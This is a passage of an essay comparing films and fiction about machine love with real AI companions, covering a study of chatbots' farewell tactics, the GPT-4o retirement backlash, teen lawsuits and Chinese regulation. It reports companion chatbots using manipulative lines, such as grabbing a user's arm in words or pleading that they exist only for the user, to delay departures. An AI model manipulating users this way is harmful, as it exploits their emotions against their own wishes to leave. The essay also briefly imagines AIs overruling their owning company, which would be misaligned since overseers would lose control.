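| A hint that she has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the person's arm (in words) and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining that she hasn't had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the person is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleading that she exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the replies must have caused the difference. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained much of it. The researchers read 250 of the longer conversations and found that three-quarters of the people had repeated that they wanted to go, many of them politely. For example, after a chatbot wrote that it was grabbing one person's arm, the person offered to come back after eight o'clock.

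The experiment shows how to delay a stranger's departure by about a minute. Nobody loved Jessie after fifteen minutes, and guilt had no measurable effect, though it might after a year together. The audit doesn't prove that the companies planned for their characters to cling to users. In three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters, which may be popular partly because they are melodramatic. But the companies do have a financial motive, since these apps earn more when people stay.

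"Ex Machina" seems to predict this kind of manipulation, but it is wrong about who benefits. Ava spends a week studying one man and manipulates him for her own ends, or at least for Nathan's test. The apps sent stock lines to a new user, and any profit went to a company.

### When the company switches it off

Chiang's novella came closest to what happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Within hours, people were protesting under the hashtag #keep4o. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers.

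Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% complained about losing something the user relied on for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared reactions in Japanese and English. One Japanese user reported crying all morning, while an English-speaking user mainly objected that the replacement reasoned badly.

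The second removal was permanent. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT already had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, and 0.1% of 400 million is 400,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were in revolt, partly because they found the newer model cold.

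Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, 29% argued that users had a right to choose or to fair treatment, and 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. These percentages are approximate because a smaller model related to GPT-4o sorted the posts into categories, but they suggest that the campaign expressed customers' complaints as well as grief.

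Smaller companies had already caused similar grief. Lai describes earlier research on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some users tried to recreate their companions on another service, much as Ana tries to move her digients. Others saw their companions as part of the app and mourned them as dead. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users felt their companions had died, although the app still worked.

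Chiang was right that most customers would move on, and that the few who did not would depend on technical decisions they could not control. The owners in his story are better off in one respect, because they have their own copies of the digients and can keep them running in private, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could download GPT-4o.

### Children, courts and regulators

In "Klara and the Sun", a companion made for teenagers is wholly devoted to the child's interests. Real AI companions are less reliable, but Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used one, and more than half did so at least a few times a month.

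Some parents of teenage users have sued chatbot companies. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot based on a character from "Game of Thrones", and she argued that it had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with her and several other families. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility.

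These cases are strong evidence that a teenager can become intensely attached to a chatbot. They are weaker evidence about what causes suicide, because a settlement leaves that question undecided. Lawsuits also can't show how often such harm occurs. No well-known film about machine love has a plot in which the machine has no plan and the person who loves it is a child.

China regulates companion services directly through its rules on human-like AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents as the date approached. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required companies to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, warn them before withdrawing a service, and let them leave easily, which Jessie probably violated by grabbing at the arm.

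### Checking the details of "Her"

Most people remember Samantha's voice, and there is some evidence that voice matters. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study to the experiment, used software to look for emotional signs such as pet names or affectionate language. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text. But people who want intimacy may simply prefer to speak. When Fang and colleagues assigned voice at random, people talked for longer but ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This advantage faded with heavy use. So voice probably makes a chatbot more engaging, but it isn't clear that it makes people fall in love.

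Samantha's 8,316 simultaneous conversations in *Her* are technically modest. Khoo (2024), in *Five Things the Movie Her Got Wrong, and a Bit Right*, asked why there were only 8,316, and whether she was short of computing power. Fang and colleagues cite 20,000 queries a second for Character.AI. If Samantha replied to each partner every ten seconds, she would send about 830 replies a second, or about 4% of Character.AI's rate.

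It is much less realistic that a single Samantha remembers all those conversations. A real model serves millions of people at once, but what one user tells it normally stays out of the others' conversations. The real equivalent of Samantha's 641 loves is 641 people who each regard the same model as their partner. Sharing a model doesn't seem to put people off, since GPT-4o's admirers knew that millions of others used it and they campaigned for it together. Theodore's shock is believable mainly because Samantha has behaved as though he were the only one. A commenter on Hanson's post wondered whether it is selfish to want exclusive love from a being that can divide its attention without giving anyone less, but that argument probably doesn't make people less jealous.

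Khoo also objected that Samantha has a life of her own when Theodore turns her sound off, whereas real chatbots are as subservient as a spreadsheet. That was a fair point in May 2024, but it is now dated because AI agents work for hours without supervision, although people still set their tasks.

The film's biggest omission is the role of the company that makes the operating systems. An advertisement at the start names the firm, but it never raises a price, changes Samantha's personality or reads Theodore's email for commercial purposes. Khoo considered the absence of money and corporate interests the film's most important departure from reality, pointing out that nobody pays a subscription, so nobody fears that a company will take the service away. Theodore does panic when Samantha briefly goes offline, a scene that now recalls OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o a few months ago.

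Quartz's *The movie 'Her' imagined perfect AI companions. We built manipulative ones instead* goes too far in arguing that no company would ever build Samantha because a companion that lets people go gives up revenue. The app Flourish let people go every time. A business that charges a flat monthly fee gains little from an extra ten minutes of chat, which adds to its computing bill, and a lot from customers who don't cancel. De Freitas and colleagues found in their last experiment that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and complain about it. Quartz says that Samantha was "effortlessly worth coming back to", and a company could make good money from a companion like that. The worry is more serious when a business depends on advertising, because each extra minute of chat brings in more revenue.

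Finally, Samantha leaves because she wants to. Khoo thought that personal AIs would never disappear while companies could charge for them every month. OpenAI did withdraw GPT-4o, but because it had newer models to offer. Anthropic has let certain Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, but the user can start another one straight away. For the ending of "Her" to happen, the AIs would have to be able to overrule the company that owns the computers. A film that took this seriously would be much more frightening, because the people left behind would be heartbroken and would also have to worry about AIs that the company couldn't control.

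### Whether anyone is there to love

People's attachment to machines is real whether or not the machines feel anything. The student who compared GPT-5 to a dead friend had lost something that mattered, even if GPT-4o had no more inner life than ELIZA. Such grief is a response to the person's own loss, so it isn't silly even if the software felt nothing.

The reverse mistake is to treat the strength of the bond as evidence that the machine loves the person back. A chatbot's warmth is weak evidence of love, because companies adjust it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said that customers could now set how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. A chatbot set to sound warm would sound much the same whether or not it felt affection. The setting doesn't prove that the chatbot feels nothing, since a drug can make a person warmer too.

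Whether or not chatbots are conscious, believing that they are can affect people. Fang and colleagues cite research in which people who thought of chatbots as conscious often reported less loneliness. They also cite research on Replika users who felt they had to look after the chatbot's needs and emotions, sometimes at the expense of their own mental health. A company can easily make a chatbot say "I exist solely for you," but the line works only on people who at least partly believe it.

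Of these stories, Chiang's depends most on whether the machine has feelings. Viewers can believe in Theodore's love without deciding whether Samantha feels anything, but Ana gives up money, jobs and much of her private life for Jax, the digient she raised. If Jax feels nothing, she made those sacrifices for a program that couldn't have missed her. If digients do have feelings, the customers who suspended theirs out of boredom wronged them.
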